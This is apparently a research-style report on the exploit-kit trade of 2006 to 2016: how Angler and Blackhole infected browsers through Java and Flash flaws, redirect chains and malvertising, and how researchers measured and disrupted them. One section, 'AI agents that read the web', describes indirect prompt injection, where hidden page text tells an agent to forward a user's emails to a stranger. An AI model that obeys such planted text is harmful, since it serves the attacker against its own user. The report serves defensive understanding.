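# Exploit kits and the mass exploitation of Java and Flash, with lessons for AI agents that read the web

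## What exploit kits were and how their use was measured

An exploit kit was a package of attack code that ran on a web server and infected people's computers when their browsers loaded a page from it. Criminals bought or rented kits from the programmers who wrote them and used them to install malware that stole banking passwords, faked clicks on advertisements, or locked a victim's files and demanded a ransom. Visiting a page was enough to install the malware, without the victim's consent and usually without their noticing. Security researchers call this a drive-by download. The trade began in 2006 and peaked from about 2010 to 2016, when first Blackhole and then Angler led the market. Both kits relied mainly on flaws in Java and Flash, which were common browser add-ons at the time.

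### Plugins, flaws and exploits

Java and Flash were plugins, add-ons that ran inside the browser and handled content the browser could not handle itself. A web page might contain a Flash video or a Java applet (a small program). The browser passed that content to the plugin, which usually ran it without asking the user, whatever site it came from. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, credits plugins, especially Flash, with helping to bring video, sound and games to the web, but also blames them for making browsing slower, less secure and more likely to crash.

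A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do things its makers never intended. An exploit is code or content that uses a flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants. Java applets, for example, normally ran in a sandbox, a confined space with little access to the rest of the computer. According to CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, a US government alert of January 2013, a flaw in Java 7 let an applet grant itself permission to run any code. An attacker could put such an applet on a web page and use it to download and run the payload, the malware that the kit's customer wanted on the machine. The kit's author supplied the exploits and the customer supplied the payload, so often one person broke into a computer and another made money from it.

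A flaw in a plugin could affect more people than a flaw in any one browser, because different browsers ran much the same plugin software. *Securing Your Web Browser*, a guide from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, explains that several browsers, including Firefox and Safari, shared one plugin standard, and that Java applets ran on any operating system. US-CERT's *Adobe Flash Updates for Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2008) says that an attacker only had to get someone to visit a site containing a specially made Flash file, and that the flaws could affect any browser or operating system with the plugin. US-CERT's August 2012 alert, *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, gave separate directions for disabling Java in Safari, Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer, and the Internet Explorer procedure was so complicated that the alert referred readers to another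 document. The payload was normally a Windows program, however, which limited most attacks to Windows computers.

### One infection from start to finish

In late April 2015, people reading eHow, a large site of how-to articles, began landing on pages run by Angler. Sophos' *A closer look at the Angler exploit kit* describes how this happened. Attackers had added a few lines of JavaScript to a code library that eHow's pages loaded. Those lines loaded a second script from optimizelys.com, an address one letter away from that of Optimizely, a legitimate company that measures web traffic. The second script added a frame to the article, which loads one web page inside another. The frame's address returned an ordinary redirect, the kind sites use when a page has moved, and the browser followed it to Angler.

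Besides hacked websites, attackers used links in spam email and malvertising to bring visitors to exploit kits, according to Chen and Li's *Evolution of Exploit Kits*, a 2015 paper from the security company Trend Micro. Malvertising means buying or hijacking online advertisements to send viewers to an attack. A filtering system often let only the visitors the attacker wanted, such as those from a particular country, through to the page that carried the attack.

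The chain ended at the exploit page, which security researchers usually call the landing page. A script there identified the visitor's browser and plugins so that the kit could choose the exploit most likely to work. Angler's script also looked for files belonging to certain antivirus products and virtual machines (simulated computers that researchers use to study malware safely), and stopped the attack if it found any. Malwarebytes' *Tools of the Trade* (2013) describes cruder kits that launched one exploit after another until one worked. A visitor whose software had no flaw that the kit could use normally left uninfected.

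A successful exploit ran a short piece of code that downloaded the payload, decrypted it and started it. Because the payload was encrypted in transit, a network filter looking for programs would not recognise it. Sophos found that Angler sometimes placed the payload directly in the memory of the exploited program and never wrote it to disk, where an antivirus scan of files might have caught it. Malwarebytes describes control panels where the kit's customers uploaded their malware, and web pages of statistics that listed each victim's location and operating system and the exploit delivered.

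### From MPack to Angler

Chen and Li date the first recorded exploit kit attack to 2006 and attribute it to WebAttacker, a kit its makers sold in the Russian underground market. MPack followed the same year and became much better known. Three Russian programmers wrote it. One of them said in an instant-message interview, published in The Register as *MPack developer on automated infection kit* (2007), that the group began testing MPack for its own use around June 2006 and was selling it by August or September. Chen and Li date the first complete version to December. A summary by the security firm iDefense, which the SANS Internet Storm Center reprinted, puts the earliest attacks in October. The dates probably differ because the sources count different things as a release.

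Blackhole appeared in 2010 and was the most widely used kit of 2012 and 2013. It faded after its author, known as Paunch, was arrested in October 2013. Researchers discovered Angler in 2013 and named it after a picture of an anglerfish in its advertisements, though its control panel used the name "XXX". Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, infers from the panel's 2010 copyright date that some form of the kit may be three years older than its discovery. Malwarebytes' *Angler* lists it as inactive since June 2016.

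These three were the best known of many exploit kits. Chen and Li put the number of kits at 70 by early 2015, including 20 that were new in 2012, and found that kits had used more than a hundred flaws since 2006. The total of 70 must include defunct kits, since fewer than 30 were active in any year.

### How researchers measured the trade

Even the sellers did not know how widely criminals used their kits. MPack's developer said customers shared no usage statistics, and guessed that the kit ran on tens of servers, with perhaps tens of thousands of hacked pages leading to them. Outsiders estimated use from malware samples, records of internet traffic, malicious pages found by crawlers and, occasionally, a criminal's server. Two studies did this in unusual detail, one while Blackhole was the dominant kit and the other while Angler was.

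*Manufacturing Compromise*, a 2012 paper by Grier, Ballard and colleagues from universities and Google, started from 77,353 malicious URLs (web addresses). These came from Google Safe Browsing, a system in which Google's own browsers visit suspicious pages and flag those that attack. The URLs were on 16,302 domains, and the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that they were legitimate sites that attackers had hacked. Following the URLs yielded 4,967 distinct malware files. The team collected another 5,341 by repeatedly visiting known addresses of two kits, Blackhole and Phoenix, for a total of 10,308. They excluded this second batch when comparing the popularity of kits, because it would have biased the result towards those two.

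The team ran the files on simulated Windows XP machines to find out what they did. The machines were cut off from the internet, and internal services imitated the websites and mail servers that the malware tried to contact. Software then grouped the files by the domains they looked up, the web requests they sent, the changes they made to the system and screenshots of what they displayed. The screenshots mattered because some programs, such as a fake version of the file-compression tool WinZip, left no other trace. Analysts labelled the groups by hand and identified 32 families of malware.

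Researchers could tell the kits apart. Blackhole's customers each used different domains, but the kit gave the rest of the address a constant form, which let Grier and colleagues tie 28 percent of the starting domains to Blackhole. Another 49 percent led straight to a malware file, and the researchers could not tell whether a kit had been involved in those cases, so the 28 percent is closer to a minimum than to a market share. Blackhole accounted for more than half of the domains that they could tie to a kit.

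Counting files says little about how many people met them, because criminals constantly repackage the same malware so that it looks new to antivirus software. Grier and colleagues therefore turned to passive DNS records. Before a browser can open a page, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), normally by asking a machine called a resolver at the user's internet provider. Passive DNS records are logs of the answers that resolvers receive. The team had records from 1 March to 20 April 2012, with about 727 million lookups on an average day. (Elsewhere in the paper they speak of 60 days, which does not quite match.)

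These logs miss some visits. A resolver keeps each answer for a set time and reuses it, and a visit during that time leaves no entry. The correction assumes that visits arrive at random at a steady average rate. The useful quantity is then the wait between the moment a stored answer expires and the next recorded lookup. For a single resolver, the visit rate λ is roughly

λ ≈ D / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_D)

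where D is the number of recorded lookups and each w is one such wait. Suppose that a resolver stores an answer for 5 minutes and the recorded lookups come 15 minutes apart. Each wait is 10 minutes, so the estimate is six visits an hour, although the log shows only four. Adding up the resolvers and multiplying by the time a domain was in use gives its total visits. For exploit pages the correction hardly mattered, since resolvers typically stored their addresses for 30 seconds and the typical gap between lookups was 16 minutes. For the hacked sites that fed them it mattered a good deal more.

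Weighting by visits considerably changed some programs' shares of drive-by malware. A program called Emit made up 12 percent of the files but under 2 percent of the traffic, while ZeroAccess made up 5 percent of the files and 35 percent of the traffic.

The weak point of the records is that one US residential internet provider supplied 75.6 percent of all the lookups, so a campaign aimed at Russia or Brazil could have been large and still have looked negligible. The estimated total of 47,250 lookups of exploit pages applies only to this sample, and a lookup doesn't show that an infection followed. Grier and colleagues were clear about this and used the estimates to rank domains and malware families, not to count victims.

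*Threat Spotlight* (Biasini, 2015) describes a study of Angler by Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco. The study began with data from July 2015 on Angler's traffic to thousands of affected users. Two hosting companies, Hetzner and Limestone Networks, carried almost three quarters of that traffic. Talos contacted both, but Biasini reports cooperation only from Limestone, which gave Talos copies of the servers' contents and recordings of their network traffic.

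The copies showed that the servers Angler's victims connected to were only relays. They passed each request to a hidden machine that held the kit, while another machine, the "health" server, checked that the relays were working and collected their logs. One relay's log showed that over 13 hours, more than 90,000 internet addresses received some kind of Angler page, but only about 9,000 received an exploit. A success rate therefore depends on which visitors are counted. Talos's figure of about 40 percent is the share of visitors who were infected after receiving an exploit, and it comes from Talos's earlier research rather than this log.

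Talos got its larger numbers by multiplying the figures from that one log. The health server communicated with 147 relays over a month, and Biasini assumes that each was about as busy as the one Talos examined, but the post gives no evidence that this relay was typical. The post also says that the health server communicated with 280 addresses in the same period and does not explain the difference. If all of those were relays, the estimates would nearly double. July 2015 was also unusual because Angler's developers added two Flash zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, and the kit's traffic peaked when they did. Figures from that month therefore probably overstate how much Angler normally depended on Flash.

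Cloaking, which means showing the attack only to chosen visitors and a harmless page to everyone else, also complicated both studies. Anyone who went straight to an Angler exploit page, rather than through the redirects, got no attack. The server that Talos examined also refused all connections from nearly five million internet addresses, in 75 consecutive blocks. Grier and colleagues list cloaking among the weaknesses of crawlers like the one they relied on. If a kit detected Google's browsers and showed them a harmless page, its pages would not have been among the 77,353. Cloaking could also raise an estimate. Many kits attacked each visitor only once, so someone who came back three times might add three lookups to the DNS records but at most one infection.

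Most other figures on exploit kits come from security companies, which mainly saw what happened to their own customers, and their counts could differ enormously. EPFL's *Blackhole exploit kit*, a second-hand, encyclopedia-style entry, gives Blackhole's share of all web threats in 2012 as 29 percent by Sophos's detections and 91 percent by those of AVG, another antivirus company. A gap that wide more likely reflects differences in the companies' customers and in what they counted as a threat than anything about the kit itself. Grier and colleagues also arrived at 29 percent for Blackhole, as a share of the domains at the end of the chain. The match with Sophos is probably a coincidence, since the two counted so differently.

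### AI agents that read the web

A web-reading agent is an AI system that reads web pages and can act for its user, for example by clicking, sending messages or paying. It reads a page's text alongside its user's instructions and can confuse the two. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that an AI system will read, to make it serve the attacker instead of its user. For example, hidden text on a shop's page might tell a visiting agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The attack needs no flawed plugin or malware, but the user is in much the same position as the people who read eHow in April 2015. In both cases, the user's software opens a page containing something an attacker put there, and the harm follows without any further decision by the user. Exploit kits turned this situation into a business that lasted a decade, which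 is why this report compares the two.

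## How visitors were routed to exploit pages and how the routes survived blocking

An exploit kit could infect only the people whose browsers reached it, and nobody visited an exploit page on purpose. The kit's customers got most of their visitors from hacked sites and malvertising, through chains of redirects like the one on eHow. The exploit page at the end of a chain often lasted only a few hours, but losing it did the business little harm because the customer could redirect visitors from the same websites to a new page.

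### Hacked websites

Hacked sites supplied the traffic for most drive-by downloads, according to Sophos. Attackers usually added an invisible frame or a script to a hacked site's pages. Sometimes they could do this without breaking in, by posting the code in a comment on a forum or blog that did not filter its users' posts.

*All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008), by researchers at Google and Johns Hopkins University, gives the broadest count of such pages. The researchers started from Google's stored copy of the web, which held billions of pages. Software scored the pages for suspicious features, such as frames in odd places or deliberately scrambled scripts. About a million URLs a day then went to a second test, where a simulated Windows computer opened each page in an unpatched Internet Explorer. The system monitored the computer for about two minutes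 for new files, new processes and changes to Windows settings. It labelled a page malicious only if it detected such changes and at least one antivirus program flagged something the page had sent.

Between January and October 2007 the team tested 66.5 million URLs this way and found 3.4 million malicious ones, on 181,699 sites. That rate, about one in twenty, is a poor estimate for the web as a whole because the first test had picked most of the URLs for looking suspicious. The 3.4 million total is probably too low, since the first test caught only about 60 percent of malicious pages at the setting the team used. Another 3.4 million URLs changed the simulated computer without any antivirus program recognising the cause, and the team counted those separately as suspicious.

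Search results give a better idea of how often people came across links to these pages. About 1.3 percent of Google searches returned at least one URL that Google had labelled malicious. Of the million URLs that appeared most often in the results, about 6,000 belonged to sites that were malicious at some point in the ten months, and these were spread about evenly through that ranking. Avoiding disreputable sites helped only a little, because adult sites were the most likely to have malicious pages but far more of the malicious pages were on ordinary sites.

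Outdated software probably let many of the attackers in. Of the malicious sites' servers that ran Apache, a widely used web server program, 38 percent reported a version with known security flaws, and another 26 percent did not report a version. Provos and colleagues did not compare these servers with those of clean sites, so the hacked sites may have been no worse maintained than others.

Most hacked sites had few visitors. In the 2012 DNS records that Grier and colleagues used, the median site at the start of a chain had 30 lookups a day, while the top 1 percent each had more than 22,548. (Google.com had 87,442 on the same scale.) The top 1 percent therefore had at least 15 times as much traffic as the less popular half of the sites combined. The lookups include people who saw only pages the attacker had not touched, so they overstate how many browsers went on to a kit. Still, an attacker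 evidently needed either many small sites or one of the few large ones.

In July 2015 Talos saw more than 15,000 sites sending visitors to Angler, and 99.8 percent of them did so fewer than ten times. The sites ranged from major news sites carrying malicious advertisements to one person's obituary on a small rural newspaper's site. Biasini concludes that attackers used most sites for a handful of victims and then removed the redirect, which made the kit hard to trace.

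That may be right, but the data came from only some of the people who reached Angler, so a site that sent hundreds of visitors there could have shown up only once or twice. The 13-hour log from one Angler relay is a useful check because it recorded everyone who connected. It lists more than 11,000 referring sites for about 90,000 visiting addresses, or roughly eight addresses per site. But the same site could also have been sending visitors to other servers. There is good evidence for a very large number of small sources, but weaker evidence that attackers quickly dropped each one.

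WeLiveSecurity's *Operation Windigo* (2014), published by the security company ESET, describes a gang that broke into servers and used them to steal passwords, send spam and redirect web visitors. Its malware affected more than 25,000 servers over two years. ESET's accompanying announcement, also titled *Operation Windigo*, estimates that the redirects put more than half a million computers a day at risk. This figure counts computers that visited the affected sites, an unknown fraction of which became infected.

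### Malicious advertisements

Attackers could use an advertisement to put their code on a busy site without hacking the site. Most web advertisements came from other companies' servers. A company that rented advertising space could rent it out again to another, which could do the same, a practice called syndication. The site's owner might know only the first company in the chain.

Provos and colleagues traced one such chain from the website of a Dutch radio station. The site showed a banner from a German advertising site, which redirected the browser to a prominent American advertiser, then to one in the Netherlands, and then to another Dutch advertisement. That advertisement contained a scrambled script pointing to another script in Austria, and the browser ended up at an Austrian exploit site that installed several pieces of malware. The researchers thought it unlikely that the first companies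 in the chain knew about this. Half of the advertisements that delivered malware did so after more than six redirects.

Advertisements accounted for only 2 percent of the malicious sites in the study, but 12 percent when sites were weighted by how often they appeared in Google's search results, because advertisers pay to be on popular sites. The attacks also came in short bursts. One change at an advertising company could put malicious content on thousands of sites almost at once, and another could remove it from all of them, whereas the owners of hacked sites each had to clean up their own. According to *Drive-by Downloads via Ads*, a section of the paper's published version, five advertising networks appeared in about three quarters of the chains, and one of the five was itself delivering the malware in almost half of the incidents involving it.

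Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012) crawled the web for three months and found that malicious advertising had affected hundreds of top-ranked sites and got into leading advertising networks, including DoubleClick. Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014), in *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, found that some ad exchanges served more malicious advertisements than others, and suggested poor filtering as the likely reason. SecurityWeek reports that this team examined more than 600,000 advertisements on 40,000 websites and judged 1 percent of them suspicious or malicious. That 1 percent includes other tricks, such as hijacked links, so the share leading to exploit kits must have been smaller.

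In the best-known case, the Dutch security company Fox-IT (2014), which monitored its clients' networks for attacks, found on 3 January 2014 that some clients had picked up malware after visiting yahoo.com. Advertisements served by Yahoo's own advertising system contained frames that sent the browser to an exploit kit called Magnitude. The kit used flaws in Java to install at least half a dozen kinds of malware, which suggested to Fox-IT that the attackers were selling their services to others.

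Fox-IT estimated from a sample of traffic that the malicious site was receiving about 300,000 visits an hour. It assumed an infection rate of 9 percent, which it called typical, and calculated 27,000 infections an hour. Nobody counted the actual infections, and Fox-IT did not explain how it scaled up its sample. It also gave no evidence that the hourly rate held for the whole campaign, so the figures cannot be used to calculate a total for the attack.

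The campaign lasted about four days. Yahoo told VatorNews that its European sites had shown the advertisements from 31 December to 3 January (*Yahoo admits that European users were hit with malware*, 2014). Fox-IT had seen signs of infection on 30 December, but Cisco's *Malicious Ads from Yahoo Just the Tip of the Iceberg* (2014) supports Yahoo's starting date. By the early evening of 3 January, traffic to the kit had dropped sharply.

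The group kept operating after the advertisements were removed, and some of its domains were still active on 9 January. Cisco found 21,971 hostnames on 393 domains in the block of internet addresses that the attack had used. All followed the same naming pattern, and many had been in use before the Yahoo incident. They usually led to an advertising scheme that paid for visitors, with no exploit kit involved. These visitors typically came from websites that the group had hacked. The group therefore drew visitors from both hacked sites and advertisements, and had more than one way to make money from them.

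### What the redirects did

Hacked pages almost never carried the attack. Grier and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of the initial pages led to an exploit on a different domain. An attacker with thousands of hacked sites could therefore send every site's visitors to a new exploit page by changing one intermediate redirect, without editing each site. Redirects also pooled visitors from many small sites. At least 46 percent of the exploit domains in the study received visitors from more than one initial URL, and Provos and colleagues had earlier found networks in which more than 21,000 sites led to a single source of malware.

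Forty-three percent of the initial domains led to more than one exploit domain. Grier and colleagues suggest that attackers may have been replacing blocked exploit domains or dividing one site's visitors among several criminals who paid for them. Both probably happened, but the data do not show which was more common.

Visitors were worth different amounts to different buyers, so the redirects also sorted them. A Russian service called Traffbiz gave website owners a banner to display. The banner sent visitors in Russia through a series of redirects to a Blackhole server, while everyone else saw an ordinary banner. The Windigo gang sorted visitors by device, sending Windows computers to an exploit kit, Mac users to advertisements for dating sites and iPhone users to pornography. This sorting also hid the exploit pages from investigators who arrived from the wrong country or on the wrong device.

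Redirects could also track who should be paid. Traffbiz's banner link contained a number identifying the website owner. Sophos found short strings of characters in the addresses that led to Angler and thought they probably served the same purpose.

Because the supply of visitors was separate from the kit, either could be replaced. The fake Optimizely address that sent eHow's readers to Angler in April 2015 appeared on other sites within days, where it led to a rival kit called Nuclear. If one kit had been shut down, the people behind that address would have lost a customer but kept their supply of visitors.

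### Why blocklists lagged

Grier and colleagues estimated how long each domain was in use from the first and last lookups in its DNS records. The median was 2.5 hours for exploit domains and 44 days for the domains at the start of the chain, in records that covered less than two months. The 44-day figure measures how long the websites were online, not how long they stayed hacked. It mainly confirms that these were established sites, while the exploit domains were disposable.

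Blocklists were of little use against exploit domains that disappeared within hours. Google's Safe Browsing list, which several browsers checked before opening a page, included only 22 percent of the exploit domains. The median listed domain received traffic for 17 hours before Google listed it and for another 11 hours afterwards. Even these figures make the list look more effective than it was, because the listed domains had a median life of two days, while a typical exploit domain was gone long before 17 hours had passed.

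The 22 percent figure, however, understates how well people were protected. Google had found the other 78 percent of exploit domains through hacked or intermediate pages it already knew about. If a browser refused to open the hacked page, its user never reached the exploit domain, whether or not that domain was listed. Grier and colleagues concluded that finding the initial pages was the more promising approach. Blocking those pages, though, also turns visitors away from legitimate sites whose owners may not know about the attack. The 11 hours of traffic after listing are also hard to interpret, since some of it must have come from browsers that did not use Google's list.

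Angler's operators could easily get new domain names. They registered many themselves and also hijacked parts of other people's domains. They changed the DNS records of legitimate domains, probably using stolen passwords, so that new subdomains pointed to the kit while the owner's website kept working. Researchers call this domain shadowing. Owners seldom check these records, and blocking the entire domain would also have blocked an innocent business. Sophos and Nominet, the registry for .uk domains, studied three domains from one hijacked account and found that the attackers rotated between them, using each in short bursts.

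In 2014 some redirects to Angler used a domain name that a script calculated each day from the date. This trick failed once researchers had worked out the formula, because they could then predict the names and block them in advance.

### Reporting servers to the companies that hosted them

Several domain names can point to the same server, so Nappa, Rafique and Caballero (2013), in *Driving in the Cloud*, tracked exploit servers by IP address. Over 11 months beginning in March 2012, they followed 488 servers, trying to download malware from each about once an hour. The median server lasted 16 hours, more than six times as long as the median exploit domain. Most were gone within a day, but one in ten lasted more than a week and a few lasted two and a half months.

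The criminals planned for these losses. Nappa and colleagues grouped servers that appeared to belong to the same people, such as those that the same domain had pointed to or that distributed an identical file. About two thirds of the operations had a single server and soon ended. The rest used an average of 6.2 servers and had a median life of 5.5 days, though some lasted months. These multi-server operations typically had only one server running on a given day, so the others were mostly replacements.

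Replacement servers were cheap. At least 60 percent of the servers were on cloud hosting services, where a customer could rent a virtual server from about $10 a month. Some companies billed by the day, so losing a server might cost a criminal less than a dollar. Some criminals did not pay at all. Biasini describes one who used stolen credit cards to obtain 815 servers in one week from Limestone, the hosting company that later cooperated with Talos. Limestone estimated its losses at about $10,000 a month.

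Nappa and colleagues tested how well hosting companies responded to complaints by reporting 19 servers that had already been running for at least 24 hours. They emailed the internet provider responsible for each address and enclosed a recording of the server infecting a test computer. Seven reports received a reply. The paper gives the unanswered share as 61 percent, although 12 out of 19 is 63 percent. Servers stayed up for an average of 4.3 days after the report, 3.0 days where the provider replied and 5.1 where it did not.

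The providers that replied handled the reports differently. One disconnected the server immediately. Another forwarded the report to the customer who rented the server and closed the case, and the server ran for 1.7 more days. In the most laborious case, the provider told the researchers to contact its customer themselves and wait five days. They did, but the server stayed up. After a second report, the customer answered but refused to act unless the researchers gave their real names, which they had withheld in case a report reached the criminals. The provider eventually had the server disconnected.

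Nineteen reports are too few for precise averages, and the researchers had no similar group of unreported servers for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether a report shortened a server's life, or by how much. The servers were also unusually long-lived, since most exploit servers would not have survived the first 24 hours. Still, the experiment shows that a server often stayed up for days after a well-documented complaint, which was ample time to set up a new one.

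### Angler's relays and its unfamiliar files

When a hosting company disconnected an Angler server, it usually removed only one of the relays, and the hidden machine that held the kit kept running. A relay needed little more than a standard web server program and instructions to pass requests along, so it was easy to replace. Relays lasted about a day on average. When one address attracted attention, the operators often moved to the next in the same block, which suggests they had spare servers waiting.

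Once the health server had collected a relay's logs, it could delete the originals, leaving less for an investigator to find. But the relays and the machines behind them exchanged messages in a recognisable form, and when Talos acted against the network in October 2015, it published rules that hosting companies could use to detect this traffic.

Antivirus programs had a similar difficulty with Angler's files. Talos collected almost 3,000 different exploit files in July 2015 and looked them up on VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus programs. Only 6 percent of the files were on the site, and usually fewer than ten programs recognised each one. Biasini considers poor antivirus coverage one of the main reasons for Angler's success.

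The 6 percent is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Talos searched by hash, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and Angler generated its components anew for each victim, according to Sophos. Most copies would have been missing from VirusTotal because nobody had uploaded that exact file. An antivirus program might still have recognised some of them from features the copies shared. The low detection rate among the known files is stronger evidence, but it is based on fewer than 200 files.

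The malware the kits installed also changed quickly. Nappa and colleagues found that criminals repackaged a typical family 5.4 times a day, compared with once every ten days in an earlier study of August 2010. An antivirus company that relied on recognising exact files would have had to obtain a new sample and send its customers an update every four or five hours.

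## Why kits relied on Java, then on Flash, and how often they succeeded

An exploit kit could infect a visitor's computer only if the computer had a flaw that one of the kit's exploits could use. Kit authors therefore wanted flaws in software that nearly everyone had installed. Java was the best target until about 2013, and Flash had replaced it by 2015. It is harder to establish how often the attacks worked, since published success rates range from 9 to 80 percent, largely because they cover different groups of visitors.

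### How a kit chose an exploit

A browser sends its name and version, and usually the name of the operating system, with every request for a page. The kit ran a script on the exploit page to list the installed plugins and their versions, then compared these with the versions its exploits could attack. Cisco's midyear security report (2015) gives an example from that February, when Adobe released Flash version 16.0.0.305 to fix a flaw that Angler was exploiting. People who still had the previous version remained targets for that exploit until they updated.

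Blackhole checked a visitor's software before attacking, according to Jones's *State of Web Exploit Kits* (2012). The first page told the visitor to wait while it loaded a second page in a hidden frame. The second page checked the operating system, browser and plugins, and launched an exploit only if it found something to attack. Angler also skipped exploits for plugins that a visitor did not have, according to Sophos.

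Many kinds of browser, even Netscape 4.0 from 1997, reached Angler's pages in July 2015, but most of the exploits went to Internet Explorer users. Biasini says this was probably because one of Angler's main exploits worked only on that browser and because Chrome and Firefox had restricted Flash.

The order in which a kit tried its exploits affects any statistics on the software it attacked. For example, 100 visitors might include 60 with a vulnerable version of Flash and 60 with a vulnerable version of Internet Explorer, with 40 people counted in both groups. If each exploit works on every vulnerable version, a kit that tries Flash first infects 60 people through Flash and another 20 through Internet Explorer, so Flash accounts for 75 percent of the infections. A kit that tries Internet Explorer first infects the same 80 people, but Internet Explorer accounts for 75 percent of the infections.

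### Why Java and Flash suited mass attack

One exploit for either plugin could reach users of several browsers, and a Java exploit could also work on several operating systems. An advertisement for Blackhole claimed that its Java exploits worked on Windows, Mac OS X and Linux, and Jones confirmed this by running them on isolated test systems. Most payloads were still Windows programs. An exception was Flashback, malware that infected Macs through a Java flaw, according to *Java Exploits are the Most Reliable Vulns* (2012), an article on the news site InternetNews.

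Java was also on most computers. Cisco's annual security report (2014) repeats a claim from Java's own website that 97 percent of business desktops and 89 percent of all U.S. desktops ran Java. Java's maker had an interest in large numbers, and these figures do not show how many computers allowed web pages to run Java or had an outdated version. But Tim Rains, a director at Microsoft, wrote in 2011 that attackers were targeting Java "because it is so ubiquitous", according to Computing's *Java is hackers' most common target*.

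New flaws kept appearing. Cisco's midyear report counts the Flash flaws published each year that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. There were 4 in 2008, 15 in 2009 and 53 in 2010. The number stayed between 41 and 57 a year through 2014, then reached 62 in the first five months of 2015. For Java, the US government's National Vulnerability Database recorded 309 flaws of all kinds in 2013.

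A kit needed only a few flaws. Jones lists 14 that Blackhole used by mid-2012: nine in Java, three in Adobe Reader (a program for PDF documents) and two in Microsoft software. Ten of the 14 dated from 2010 or earlier. The list may be incomplete, because it omits a Flash flaw that Jones mentions elsewhere. Phoenix, a rival kit, used 13 flaws, only three of them in Java. Kit developers rarely looked for zero-days or bought them, because old exploits worked well enough on the many computers whose owners had not installed updates.

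The exploits were also very reliable. *MalwareLab* (Allodi, Kotov and Massacci, 2013) describes a failed experiment that showed this. The researchers, at the University of Trento, wanted to measure how often individual exploits worked. They set up about 40 vulnerable combinations of software on each of several versions of Windows XP, with only one flaw open to attack at a time. Many exploits work by corrupting a program's memory, and the researchers expected success to depend on what was in the browser's memory, so they opened a random number of other web pages before each attack.

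This made no difference. Each exploit either worked every time or never worked, so there was no variation to measure. Allodi and colleagues then looked into why. Exploits that corrupted memory first filled it with hundreds of megabytes of copies of the attack code, so the program was almost certain to run one when it went wrong. The Java exploits used Java's own functions to download and start the malware, and Windows' defences had no effect on them.

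That last point may help explain why kits preferred Java at first, even though Flash had dozens of serious flaws a year during the same period. The experiment also suggests that if a kit infected one visitor in ten, most of the other nine probably escaped because they had software it could not attack, rather than because a suitable exploit failed.

### The shares of Java and Flash by year

Security companies published many figures on the software that attackers targeted, but each company's products counted something different.

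The earliest figure here comes from Microsoft. eWeek's *Cyber Attackers Successfully Exploiting Java Flaw in Outdated Software* cites Rains as writing that Java accounted for between a third and a half of the attacks that Microsoft's security software blocked in the year to June 2011. The software blocked more than 27.5 million Java exploits in that time. Computing magazine describes the same fraction as a share of exploited vulnerabilities, which is more plausible because much malware uses no exploit.

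Cisco's annual report for 2014 gives two very different figures for Java in 2013. Java was responsible for 91 percent of the compromises recorded by FireAMP, a product that ran on customers' computers and identified the program that caused each one. Cisco later reported that this had risen to 93 percent by May 2014. Java's share of all the web malware that Cisco's customers encountered varied between 5 and 14 percent from month to month. Neither figure is Java's share of all exploits, because the web malware total included scams, adware and other things that did not depend on an exploit, and the FireAMP breakdown had no category for Flash or browsers.

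Microsoft's *Keeping Adobe Flash Player* (2016) counts harmful objects (plugin content such as Java applets or Flash files) that the company's software detected on malicious web pages. The table lists these figures beside two counts for Angler alone.

| Period | Source | What the figure counts | Java | Flash | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 to June 2011 | Microsoft, reported by eWeek | Exploit attempts that Microsoft's software blocked | One third to one half | No figure | No figure |
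| January to November 2013 | Cisco | Web malware that customers encountered, by month | 5–14% | No figure | No figure |
| 2013 | Cisco | Compromises on customers' computers, by the program that caused them | 91% | No category | Microsoft Office 6%, Adobe Reader 3% |
| May 2014 | Cisco | The same | 93% | No figure | No figure |
| 2014, highest quarters | Microsoft | Harmful objects detected on malicious pages | Almost half | No figure | No figure |
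| 2015, by quarter | Microsoft | The same | Negligible by the end of the year | 93.3–99.2% | No figure |
| April 2015 | Sophos | Malware that Angler delivered, by the software exploited | None | 41% | Internet Explorer 59% |
| July 2015 | Biasini | Exploits that Angler sent to visitors | None | Almost 75% | Internet Explorer just over 20%, Silverlight about 2% |

The rows for 2015 show how much the results depend on the method. Microsoft found that more than nine in ten harmful objects were Flash files, while Sophos found that Angler, the leading kit, delivered most of its malware through Internet Explorer. Both can be right, because Microsoft's count of objects probably left out attacks on the browser itself, which need no plugin.

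Something similar happened with Blackhole in the second half of 2011, when Microsoft recorded a steep rise in exploits delivered through HTML or JavaScript, the languages of ordinary web pages, and attributed it mainly to that kit. Yet most of the flaws on Jones's list for Blackhole were in Java. Microsoft's software presumably detected the script on the exploit page and counted it as an HTML or JavaScript exploit, whichever program the kit would have attacked next.

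These figures therefore cannot form a single trend line. They consistently show Java as a leading target from 2010 to 2013, and all three counts for 2015 show that it had almost disappeared. The evidence that Flash was ahead of Internet Explorer in 2015 is less consistent.

### How Flash replaced Java

Java attacks declined after Java and the main browsers began to block applets they had once run automatically, or to ask users before running them. Cisco (2015) found that Java exploits in its logs had fallen by 34 percent. It also counted 19 urgent new Java flaws in 2014, down from 54 the year before, and no new Java zero-days. The total number of Java flaws fell less sharply, with the National Vulnerability Database recording 253 in 2014, 18 percent fewer than in 2013. The new restrictions and the drop in urgent flaws probably mattered more to the decline in attacks than the total number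 of flaws.

This decline is compatible with FireAMP's figure of 93 percent for May 2014. FireAMP had no category for Flash, so a shift from Java to Flash would not have lowered Java's share. The number of Java compromises could have fallen sharply while the percentage stayed high.

As attackers moved to Flash, they also targeted Silverlight, Microsoft's rival to it. Silverlight exploits rose by 228 percent in Cisco's logs but remained rare. Early in 2015, a run of serious Flash flaws gave the kits much more to exploit. Sophos lists six that Angler quickly began to use, and Cisco found that a competing kit, Nuclear, exploited one of them just as quickly. Cisco says Flash attacks grew that spring because kits regularly added new exploits and many users were slow to update.

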